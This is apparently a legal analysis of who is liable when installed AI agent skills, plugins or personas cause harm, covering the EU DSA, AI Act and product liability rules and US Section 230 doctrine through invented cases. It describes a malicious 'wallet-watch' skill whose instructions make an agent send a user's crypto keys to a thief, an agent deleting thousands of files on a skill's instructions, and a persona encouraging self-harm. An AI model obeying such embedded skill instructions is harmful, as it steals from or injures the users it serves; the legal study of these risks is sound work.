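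A scanner's flag is weak evidence that a host has found something if only a few flags in a hundred are right. A notice that names a skill and shows it stealing passwords is strong evidence. A host could lose its protection in a case like that of the skill that stayed on ClawHub after JFrog had disclosed it, if anyone at OpenClaw had seen the disclosure.

Photo-tidy, by contrast, may not be illegal. Its rule for recognising duplicates is bad, and anyone who notifies the directory of this is reporting a bug. If the directory left the skill up after ten such notices, Anna could argue under national law that it had been careless, but the DSA would do little to help her show that it had hosted illegal content.

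The exemption also covers only content that users supply, so Character.AI would struggle to claim it for its model's replies, much as it would under Section 230.

### Duties to publishers and users

The DSA's other duties depend on the kind of service.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Let anyone report illegal content; give reasons for removing or restricting users' content | Every hosting service |
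| Run a free complaints system in which software alone doesn't decide; send reasons for removals to a public database | Online platforms, except small firms |
| Collect traders' names, contact details and identity documents before they can sell | Platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders, except small firms |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks; pay for independent audits; give approved researchers access to data | Services that the European Commission has designated, normally with at least 45 million monthly EU users |

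A small firm here has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

Some current practices fit badly with these rules. OpenAI reserves the right to remove a plugin without notice and for any reason, but a European publisher would be entitled to a statement of reasons if OpenAI removed the plugin for breaking its policies. It is less clear that the rule covers rejections before publication, which the developers on OpenAI's forum were complaining about. If ClawHub is a platform and its operator isn't a small firm, its automatic bans would need a complaints process that involves a person.

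The public database could also supply part of the enforcement record that OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish. Each entry records the reason for a restriction and whether the service used automated tools.

### Which directories are platforms

An online platform is a hosting service that distributes its users' information to the public. No EU court has ruled on a package directory, so these are estimates:

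| Directory | Online platform? | Marketplace for traders? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plugin directory | Probably | Possibly, where users accept a business's terms through the listing |
| Anthropic's directories | Probably | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Character.AI | Probably, for public characters | Probably not, since most creators are hobbyists |
| ClawHub | It works like one, but the DSA covers only services normally provided for remuneration | Doubtful |
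| Official MCP Registry | Doubtful, because it is a community project | Probably not |

The first three have good precedents. The Commission's first group of designated platforms included Apple's App Store and Google Play, according to dig.watch's *European Commission identifies initial group of Extremely Large Online Platforms*. The Commission classes Roblox as a platform because its users create games and publish them for others, according to its press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Character.AI's users similarly create characters and publish them for others.

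None of the 28 services designated by then was a directory of AI packages. ChatGPT was designated as a search engine, and its stricter duties begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the decision was based on the 159.1 million European users of ChatGPT's search function, and that the status of the ordinary chat is unsettled. They think there is a case for treating the chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

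The same argument might also apply to plugins, especially those that supply material for search answers. If it succeeded, approved researchers could ask OpenAI for data on how its plugin reviews work. The argument would be hard to make for a skill that only organizes photographs.

### What the AI Act adds

Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The company that sells Anna's agent is a provider. Anna is not a deployer, because she was using the agent for a personal purpose, tidying family photographs.

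Tom has published instructions for an AI system, not a system of his own. He also hasn't become the provider of the underlying model, because writing a SKILL.md file uses no computing power. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on that role only if the modification uses a large amount of computing power. The usual threshold is a third of the original training compute. If Tom put a persona on his own website under his own brand, using a rented model, he would probably be the provider of a new AI system, even though he hadn't trained anything.

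Responsibility is harder to assign when a package gives a general system a high-risk purpose. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use. A skill called "cv-ranker" arguably changes the purpose of the agent that loads it, so its author could owe these duties. The author would reply that the employer made the change by installing the skill. The Act was written for companies that adapt whole systems, and it doesn't settle whether the author or the employer made the change.

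The duties have started in stages:

- Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain practices, including AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause serious harm.
- Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and share information with companies that build on them.
- August 2026 was the date for transparency rules, including telling people when they are talking to an AI system. Bast (2026), in *Neue Gesetze im August 2026*, lists the labelling of AI content among that month's changes.

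Most of the Act's duties for high-risk uses were also originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Cv-ranker's author should therefore check the amended text before relying on the original date. Photo-tidy isn't a high-risk use, so these duties don't apply to it.

The AI Act lets Anna complain to a regulator but gives her no right to compensation. It could still help her indirectly if the agent's maker had broken a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, because the Product Liability Directive would then presume a defect.

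### Anna's best claim

Anna's best claim is probably against the company that makes the agent, and it doesn't depend on whether photo-tidy is a product. She can argue that the agent itself was defective, because an agent that permanently deletes thousands of files on a stranger's instructions, without asking or first moving them to a recycle bin, is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under the directive, courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with the agent, and its maker can easily foresee that people will use it with skills. Tom's mistake doesn't reduce what the company owes Anna, and the company can't exclude her claim in its terms of service.

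The company's best reply is that Anna asked for the deletions. How strong that is depends on what she saw:

| Changed fact | Effect |
|---|---|
| The agent showed her the 4,000 files and she approved their deletion | The court may find no defect, or reduce her award for her own carelessness |
| The agent gave only a general warning that skills can be risky | Little; a warning doesn't make a defective product safe |
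| The agent is free, non-commercial open-source software that Anna runs herself | Its developers are exempt, as Tom is |
| Tom earns commission from links in the skill | She can probably sue Tom as well, if photo-tidy counts as software |

In the third case, she may have nobody to sue under the directive except perhaps the supplier of a commercial model, and she would have to show that the model was defective. Her remaining claim would be against Tom, for negligence under national law.

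### The law that the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such claims easier. Courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after seeing no prospect of agreement.

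Critics say this left a gap. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses how difficult it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system, and the case for a new European law. Jahangir notes that recent incidents with agents have also raised the question of harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive may not cover such harm, because it applies only to products that have been placed on the market or put into service.

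*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about reviving the rules. A Green MEP argued for them by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The directive that takes effect on 9 December already treats a commercial agent much like the charger, so the comparison is slightly misplaced. But the directive excludes cases such as financial loss, privacy breaches, harm to businesses and free software from hobbyists, where victims must still prove fault under 27 different national laws. The withdrawn proposal's presumption about causation might not have helped Anna much against Tom either, because she would still have had to prove that he, a hobbyist who gave away a bad skill, had been careless.

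## Who pays when an installed skill or persona causes harm

The EU's new product liability rules exclude purely financial loss. American law often excludes it too, but less directly.

Dana, in California, pays for an agent that works on her computer. She installs wallet-watch, a free skill advertised as providing a daily summary of her cryptocurrency. Its setup instructions tell the agent to find the private keys to her wallet and send them to an outside address "for verification". Anyone who has the keys can spend the money, and no bank can reverse the payment. By the next morning, a thief has taken $20,000. Nobody can connect the publisher's account name to a person. Separate companies run the skill directory, make the agent and supply the model.

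### What the contracts settle

Under Anthropic's terms for publishers, in a copy from June 2026, and OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), the publisher promises to cover the company's losses, and the company may inspect packages but accepts no duty to do so. OpenClaw's usage rules for ClawHub and the MCP Registry's terms, from Model Context Protocol (2025), contain no promise to cover losses.

| Directory | Indemnity from publishers | Monitoring |
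|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Covers claims related to the package or to users' interactions with it | "Not obligated to monitor", but may test or remove packages at any time |
| OpenAI | Covers other people's claims related to the app, including legal fees | No obligation, but may review, test or remove apps at any time |
| ClawHub | None in the usage rules | May use automated checks, user reports and staff review |
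| MCP Registry | None | Takes no responsibility for listed servers and advises users to evaluate each one |

Anthropic's wording is broad enough to cover a publisher who did nothing wrong. If Claude misread a harmless skill and deleted a customer's files, the customer's claim would still relate to an interaction with the skill, and Anthropic could try to pass the claim on to the publisher. Anthropic might not succeed, because California courts usually don't read general wording like this as covering a company's own active negligence.

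OpenAI's indemnity may not cover wallet-watch. It applies to "apps", which the terms define as connectors and similar tools that link to an outside service. A plugin that contains only a skill doesn't clearly fit that definition.

OpenAI's contract with users, like its contract with developers, shifts risk away from OpenAI. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, people use third-party apps at their own risk, and such apps are "not developed or verified by OpenAI". OpenAI nevertheless awards some plugins an "OpenAI Verified" badge, so a user may see the badge on a plugin after agreeing that OpenAI has not verified it.

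The publishers' promises don't bind Dana, because she didn't make them. Suppose she sues the directory, wins $20,000 and costs it $60,000 in legal fees. The directory must pay her, and can then demand $80,000 from the publisher. If the publisher is a throwaway account, the directory will get nothing. The promise is most useful against an honest hobbyist who gave a real name, and who could owe the full $80,000 even though the skill was free.

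Dana can't easily enforce the publisher's promises herself either. Tushnet (2026), in *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans*, describes a case in which users of the subscription site OnlyFans tried to rely on its contract with creators. The court didn't let them because the contract expressly gave outsiders no rights. Anthropic's directory terms contain no such clause, but under California law Dana would still have to show that benefiting users was a motivating purpose of the contract.

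*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that platforms rarely have clear ways to assign responsibility when a third party's skill causes harm. Dana must therefore rely mostly on the general law:

| Defendant | Legal theory | What Dana must prove | Best defence | Chance of collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Theft and fraud | The skill sent her keys to the thief | None, if she has found the right person | Very low |
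| Directory | Misleading statements about safety | Which statement she relied on, and why it was false | Section 230; the thief caused the loss | Low |
| Host application | Misleading statements about the agent; careless design | The agent lacked a promised or reasonable safeguard | Her contract; no negligence claim for purely financial loss | Low, but the best of the four |
| Model provider | Defective component | The model itself was defective and caused the loss | It supplied a general-purpose model and didn't design the agent | Very low |

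### Finding the publisher

The claim against the publisher is the easiest to prove. A saved copy of SKILL.md and the agent's log would show the skill's instructions and where the keys were sent. Section 230 doesn't protect people from claims over their own content.

Dana can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the directory, GitHub and the company hosting the outside address to hand over account records. Most cryptocurrencies record transfers publicly, so she can also trace the money and hope it reaches an exchange that verifies its customers' identities. A careful thief will have given false details and used a foreign exchange. The search could easily cost more than $20,000.

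The thief might instead have hijacked an honest author's account. Dana could then find the author, but she would have to prove the author was careless, perhaps by reusing a password. The rule on financial loss, explained below, would probably defeat that claim.

### Amazon and other people's products

The most promising argument for making a directory pay comes from lawsuits over goods sold by outside sellers on Amazon. In Oberdorf v. Amazon (2019), a dog collar broke and the leash sprang back into Heather Oberdorf's face, blinding her in one eye. Nobody could find the seller, The Furry Gang. A panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, held that Amazon counted as a seller and could be strictly liable. The full court set that decision aside and asked Pennsylvania's highest court to rule on the question, but the parties settled before it did.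 The panel's decision is therefore not binding, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

In Bolger v. Amazon (2020), a replacement laptop battery exploded and badly burned Angela Bolger. Amazon had stored the battery, taken her payment, shipped it in Amazon packaging and charged the outside seller fees. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable whether or not it called itself a seller. In Loomis v. Amazon (2021), another California court reached a similar result over a hoverboard fire, even though the outside seller, not Amazon, had shipped the hoverboard.

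Courts elsewhere have disagreed. In Amazon v. McMillan (2021), a toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control, and the Texas Supreme Court ruled for Amazon because Amazon had never held title to the remote. Amazon also won Stiner v. Amazon (2020) in Ohio's highest court and Erie Insurance v. Amazon (2019) in a federal appeals court applying Maryland law.

A skill directory resembles Amazon in that it displays the package, often delivers it and can expel the publisher. But Amazon earned money from each sale, and wallet-watch was free. A court might also treat a page of instructions as information, whereas a battery is plainly a product. Even if Dana overcame both problems, her loss was financial, and strict product liability covers injuries to people and damage to property.

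### The limit on financial loss

Negligence has a similar limit, the economic loss rule. In Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), businesses near a huge gas leak sued for lost income. California's Supreme Court held that they couldn't recover it because they had suffered no injury or property damage. The rule exists because financial losses can spread so widely that one careless act might otherwise create almost unlimited liability. Courts make exceptions where the two sides had a special relationship, but the operator of a directory with millions of users would deny having one with Dana.

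Dana could reply that stolen coins are property, while the businesses lost only future income. Terpin v. AT&T Mobility (2024) suggests that this won't be enough. Thieves took over Michael Terpin's phone number and stole $24 million in cryptocurrency. The Ninth Circuit held that the economic loss rule barred his negligence claims against AT&T, but let him pursue a claim under federal telecommunications law. Terpin had a contract with AT&T, so Dana could try to distinguish her case against a directory that she had no contract with.

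If wallet-watch had emptied Dana's bank account instead, federal rules on unauthorised electronic transfers would probably have required her bank to refund most of the money, provided she reported it promptly, but nobody has that duty for a wallet she controls herself.

### Fake wallets in Apple's and Google's stores

Hadona Diep and Ryumei Nagao, whose losses closely resemble Dana's, sued Apple after downloading Toast Plus, a fake cryptocurrency wallet, from its App Store. Diep lost about $5,000 and Nagao about $500,000 (Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230*).

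In *Hadona Diep v. Apple, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the negligence claim, because approving an app, monitoring it and failing to remove it are all decisions about what to publish. But Section 230 did not bar claims that Apple had misled customers about the store's safety, because Apple had made those statements itself. Apple's terms of service also could not exclude liability for its own false statements. The court didn't decide whether Apple's statements were false, and the decision isn't binding precedent.

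Dana's best claim against the directory would therefore be based on what it told her about its checks. Three other victims of fake cryptocurrency apps, one of whom had lost $1,236,000, made this kind of claim in *Kapil v. Apple, Inc* (2025) in the Northern District of California. The judge dismissed the case but allowed them to amend it, because they hadn't identified which of Apple's statements they had read before downloading the apps. They also couldn't get restitution from Apple for money that had gone to the thieves. If Dana went straight from a search result to "Install", she would also have difficulty identifying a statement she had read beforehand.

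*Ramirez et al v Apple Inc* (2026) is another attempt to hold Apple liable, this time over a fake version of Sparrow, a Bitcoin wallet. The plaintiffs lost about $875,000, $840,000 and $120,000, and their complaint quotes years of Apple's statements about safety. It also includes claims of negligence and strict product liability, which are the hardest to win because of Section 230 and the limits on recovering financial losses.

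The plaintiffs in the Sparrow case may have better evidence that Apple knew of the problem. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Over Fake Bitcoin Wallet Scam in App Store* (2026) reports that Sparrow's developer complained publicly in January 2024 that a fake was still in the store weeks after he had reported it. The thefts took place in mid-2025. Apple says it acted swiftly to remove apps impersonating Sparrow. Law360's *Apple Wants Fake Crypto Wallet Apps Suit Tossed* reports that Apple has asked the judge to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs blame it for what criminals did. The trial judge in Diep's case gave that argument some support, noting in a footnote that the app developers' own fraud made it harder to show that Apple had caused the loss (quoted in Goldman, *Section 230 Protect Apple’s App Store from Claims Over Cryptocurrency Theft*).

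Courts haven't settled whether Section 230 protects an app store's own statements about safety. Tushnet describes how the plaintiff in Hemry v. Google, decided on 28 September 2026, had downloaded Watsans, a fraudulent investment app, from the Google Play Store. A federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred the claim that Google had falsely advertised the store as safe, but allowed the plaintiff to amend it, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The judge could depart from Diep because that decision isn't binding.

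Goldman prefers the result in Hemry. He argues that a plaintiff can always find some sentence about safety on a website and use it to get around Section 230. A company seeking early dismissal can't answer by proving that the sentence was true. This complaint is fair for vague slogans such as "a safe and trusted place", but less convincing when a directory's operator makes a specific claim about its checks, because the operator knows what checks it runs and can describe them accurately.

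A company that loses a Section 230 argument also can't appeal immediately without permission. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's early appeals on this issue. Without permission to appeal, a company must keep litigating, which gives plaintiffs more bargaining power.

### Reviewing, badging and recommending

Congress passed Section 230 partly to stop the law from punishing companies that review content. In Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995), a New York court had treated an online service as the publisher of its users' messages because it moderated them. Under Diep's reasoning, a directory that scans wallet-watch and wrongly approves it has made a protected publishing decision, and so has a directory that lists it without scanning it.

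Review still exposes the directory to some legal risk, because Dana could use a logged warning about wallet-watch in any claim that Section 230 doesn't cover. But since most flags are false alarms, the directory could reasonably argue that a single flag didn't amount to knowledge unless a person had confirmed it.

A company can also take on a duty by starting to protect people. In Fox v. Amazon (2019), a federal appeals court applying Tennessee law held that Amazon wasn't the seller of a hoverboard that had burned down a family's house. But because Amazon had emailed buyers about the hoverboards' dangers, the court let the family argue that the company had taken on a duty to warn them and had warned them carelessly. This rule generally concerns physical harm, so it wouldn't help Dana, but it could matter when a persona leads to an injury.

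A badge exposes a directory to more liability than an unannounced review because the badge is the directory's own statement. In Hanberry v. Hearst (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation because the seal implied that someone had taken reasonable care to examine the shoes. A "Verified" badge on wallet-watch would give Dana a similar argument. Unlike ordinary negligence, misrepresentation can cover financial loss. Anthropic's warning that verification "isn't a security audit" weakens the argument only if users see it.

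Recommendations fall in between. In Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a website whose software had recommended a discussion group where a user found a drug dealer. But if an agent tells Dana that wallet-watch is "a safe way to track your coins", the company's model has written a new sentence. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes Bouck v. Meta, where scammers had used Meta's AI tools to improve their advertisements. The judge let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding fraud proceed because Meta had allegedly helped create the advertisements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that the plaintiffs lost anyway, so losing Section 230's protection doesn't by itself make a company liable.

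A platform takes on more legal risk when it works closely with publishers. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes EZ Lynk as a type of app store whose apps customise vehicles. The Second Circuit held in 2025 that Section 230 didn't protect EZ Lynk at an early stage of the case, because the government alleged that it had worked with the developers of software that disabled emissions controls. OpenAI's work with selected developers involves it more in their plugins than a scan would, though that work is nothing like helping them break the law.

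Liability can also depend on whether a store takes payments. In litigation over casino apps, *In re Google Play Store* separates three theories against app stores: that they promoted the apps, processed the payments and helped developers increase revenue. Judge Edward Davila ruled in September 2025 that Section 230 didn't apply and let most of the state consumer claims continue, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Apple denied Section 230 immunity in US casino app litigation* (2025). The Ninth Circuit was considering an appeal in July 2026, when the privacy group EPIC argued against immunity in *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026). A directory of free skills takes no payments, so Dana couldn't use the payment theory against it.

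American law therefore discourages directories from advertising their reviews more than from doing them. A directory is safest if it reviews packages carefully and says very little about it. This is unfortunate for users, who need to know which packages somebody has reviewed.

### The agent and the model

The agent's maker could have stopped the theft by keeping the agent away from private keys, or by making it ask Dana before sending anything to an unfamiliar address. Section 230 should be less of an obstacle to a claim against the maker, because Dana would be challenging the maker's own design.

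*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), a security study, treats the host application as central because all communication between servers, models and users goes through it. It recommends keeping lists of verified servers and known malicious ones, and supervising tools while they run. Dana could cite this to show that safer designs were possible. The study also found that basic precautions were largely missing in practice, so the maker could argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence, but not as a complete defence.

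The economic loss rule remains the main problem with a negligence claim. Dana would have a much stronger claim if the maker had made a specific promise. If it had advertised that its agent always asks before sharing passwords or keys, and Dana had bought it for that reason, she could sue over a false statement about the maker's own product. The maker's best reply would be that she had switched the confirmations off.

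The model provider is a more remote defendant. Dana would have to show that the model was defective, and the fact that it followed a bad instruction may not prove that. Evidence that comparable models refused the same instruction in the same agent would help her. The provider would answer that it supplied a general-purpose model, did not choose which files the agent could reach, and had no contract with her. California's AB 316 bars the provider from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the provider could still dispute the defect. If one company ran the directory, the agent and the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic can, Dana could combine these claims, and the company could shift blame only to the publisher.

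Even a reasonable claim might not be worth bringing. If Dana had a one-in-five chance of recovering the full $20,000, her claim would be worth $4,000 before costs. A lawyer working for a third of the award would earn about $1,300 on average. She could sue without a lawyer in California's small claims court, but individuals can claim at most $12,500 there.

### A persona on the user's own computer

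In the second invented claim, Marcus, a 24-year-old in California, runs a free, open-source agent on his own computer with an open-weight model. He installs Vesper, a companion persona that a hobbyist wrote and published in an online directory. Over six weeks, Vesper's replies increasingly encourage him to harm himself. He is seriously injured and wants to sue.

Marcus has a physical injury, so the limit on financial loss no longer stands in his way. But most of the defendants who could pay have gone:

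| Role | In Dana's claim | In Marcus's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | An untraceable thief | A hobbyist whom he may be able to identify |
| Directory | A company that listed the skill | A site that listed the persona and never saw a conversation |
| Host application | A company with paying customers | Marcus runs it himself, using code that volunteers gave away |
| Model provider | A company that generated the replies on its own servers | An organisation that released the model's files and then had no part in the conversation |

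Marcus would struggle to hold the agent's volunteer developers strictly liable, because strict liability applies to people in the business of supplying products. To prove negligence, he would have to show that they should have foreseen and prevented the harm, but they couldn't detect his conversations or force him to install an update.

The organisation that released the model might be able to pay. Marcus could argue that it should have trained the model not to encourage self-harm under any persona. That claim is untested, and it becomes much weaker if he used a version whose safeguards somebody else had removed, as often happens with open-weight models.

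The directory would rely on Section 230, because it displayed the hobbyist's file unchanged. American courts generally apply that protection even when someone has warned the service about the content, whereas protection under the EU's Digital Services Act can be lost after a warning. The directory's contract would probably protect it too. The *Terms of Service* of ClawSouls, a directory of installable personas, ban harmful content but offer the service "as is" and disclaim liability as far as the law allows.

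The remaining possible defendant is Vesper's author. As with a Character.AI creator, the claim would depend mainly on whether the profile itself encouraged self-harm. Marcus would also have to deal with the traditional view that deliberate self-harm is the injured person's own act, although courts make exceptions.

Marcus has the model, the persona and perhaps the full conversation, so an expert could replay the conversation with and without Vesper's profile. He can probably prove what happened more easily than a Character.AI user could, but his defendant has much less money than Character.AI.

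A hobbyist's home insurance might pay. American homeowners' policies usually cover accidental injuries that the policyholder causes to other people, but not intentional harm or business activities. Marcus would therefore have a reason to describe the author as careless instead of malicious, even if the profile suggested malice.

If Marcus had used the same persona with a model running on a company's servers, that company would have generated every reply and might have detected the danger. He would then have a defendant able to pay damages and a claim closer to Garcia's.

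### Proposals for sharing the cost

The broadest proposal, in *Delegation Rights* (2026), is to assign legal responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. An agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the user's authorisation and for failing to keep required logs. Account holders would be responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings, and the outside services that agents use would be responsible for negligence in basic security.

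This would help Dana, because she hadn't authorised sending her keys to a stranger, but it wouldn't help Marcus, because he controlled the agent himself. The maker of Dana's agent could pay and could also prevent the next theft. But the paper's list doesn't include the author of a skill or the directory that lists it.

*When MCP Servers Attack* recommends that directories act first, by auditing servers before release and monitoring them afterwards. It proposes these as security practices, not legal duties. Congress would probably have to narrow Section 230 before users could enforce them in court, because approval and monitoring count as publishing decisions under *Diep*.

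Publisher verification is cheaper and would make an indemnity worth something. It would also have given Dana somebody to sue. However, thieves can use stolen identities, and postmark-mcp's developer apparently used a real name. Some honest authors, such as someone who writes a persona about surviving abuse, also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A directory could verify their identities privately and disclose them only under a court order.

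Insurance would provide money even when nobody can find the publisher. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk providers may need to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. A $20,000 bond for each publisher would cover Dana's loss but drive out nearly every hobbyist. Since 2021, Amazon has required sellers with more than $10,000 in monthly sales to carry liability insurance. A sales threshold wouldn't work for free skills, so a directory would have to use something like the number of installs or the access a skill needs.

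A directory could instead insure its users as a group. If 50 users each lost $20,000 in a year, covering them would cost $1 million, or $1 per user for a directory with a million users. But cryptocurrency theft is easy to fake. A dishonest user could publish a malicious skill, install it and send the money to another wallet they own. An insurer would need evidence from the agent's logs, and would probably cap each payment.

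A safe harbour for review would protect directories that met standards such as scanning packages before listing them and acting quickly on reports. Similarly, California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let AI developers gain a legal defence through certification by an approved private body. *SoK* also calls for certification that rewards dependable skills.

Section 230 already protects directories from most negligence claims without requiring any review. A conditional safe harbour would add little unless Congress narrowed that protection or the safe harbour also covered statements and badges that accurately describe a directory's review. Covering those statements and badges seems worthwhile because it would let directories tell users more about their checks.

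Scanners' miss rates vary so widely that a law that only required directories to run a scanner could shield a directory from liability even if its scanner caught almost nothing. Protection should depend on the scanner's measured results on recent attacks, and a directory should lose that protection if it ignores a credible report about a specific package.
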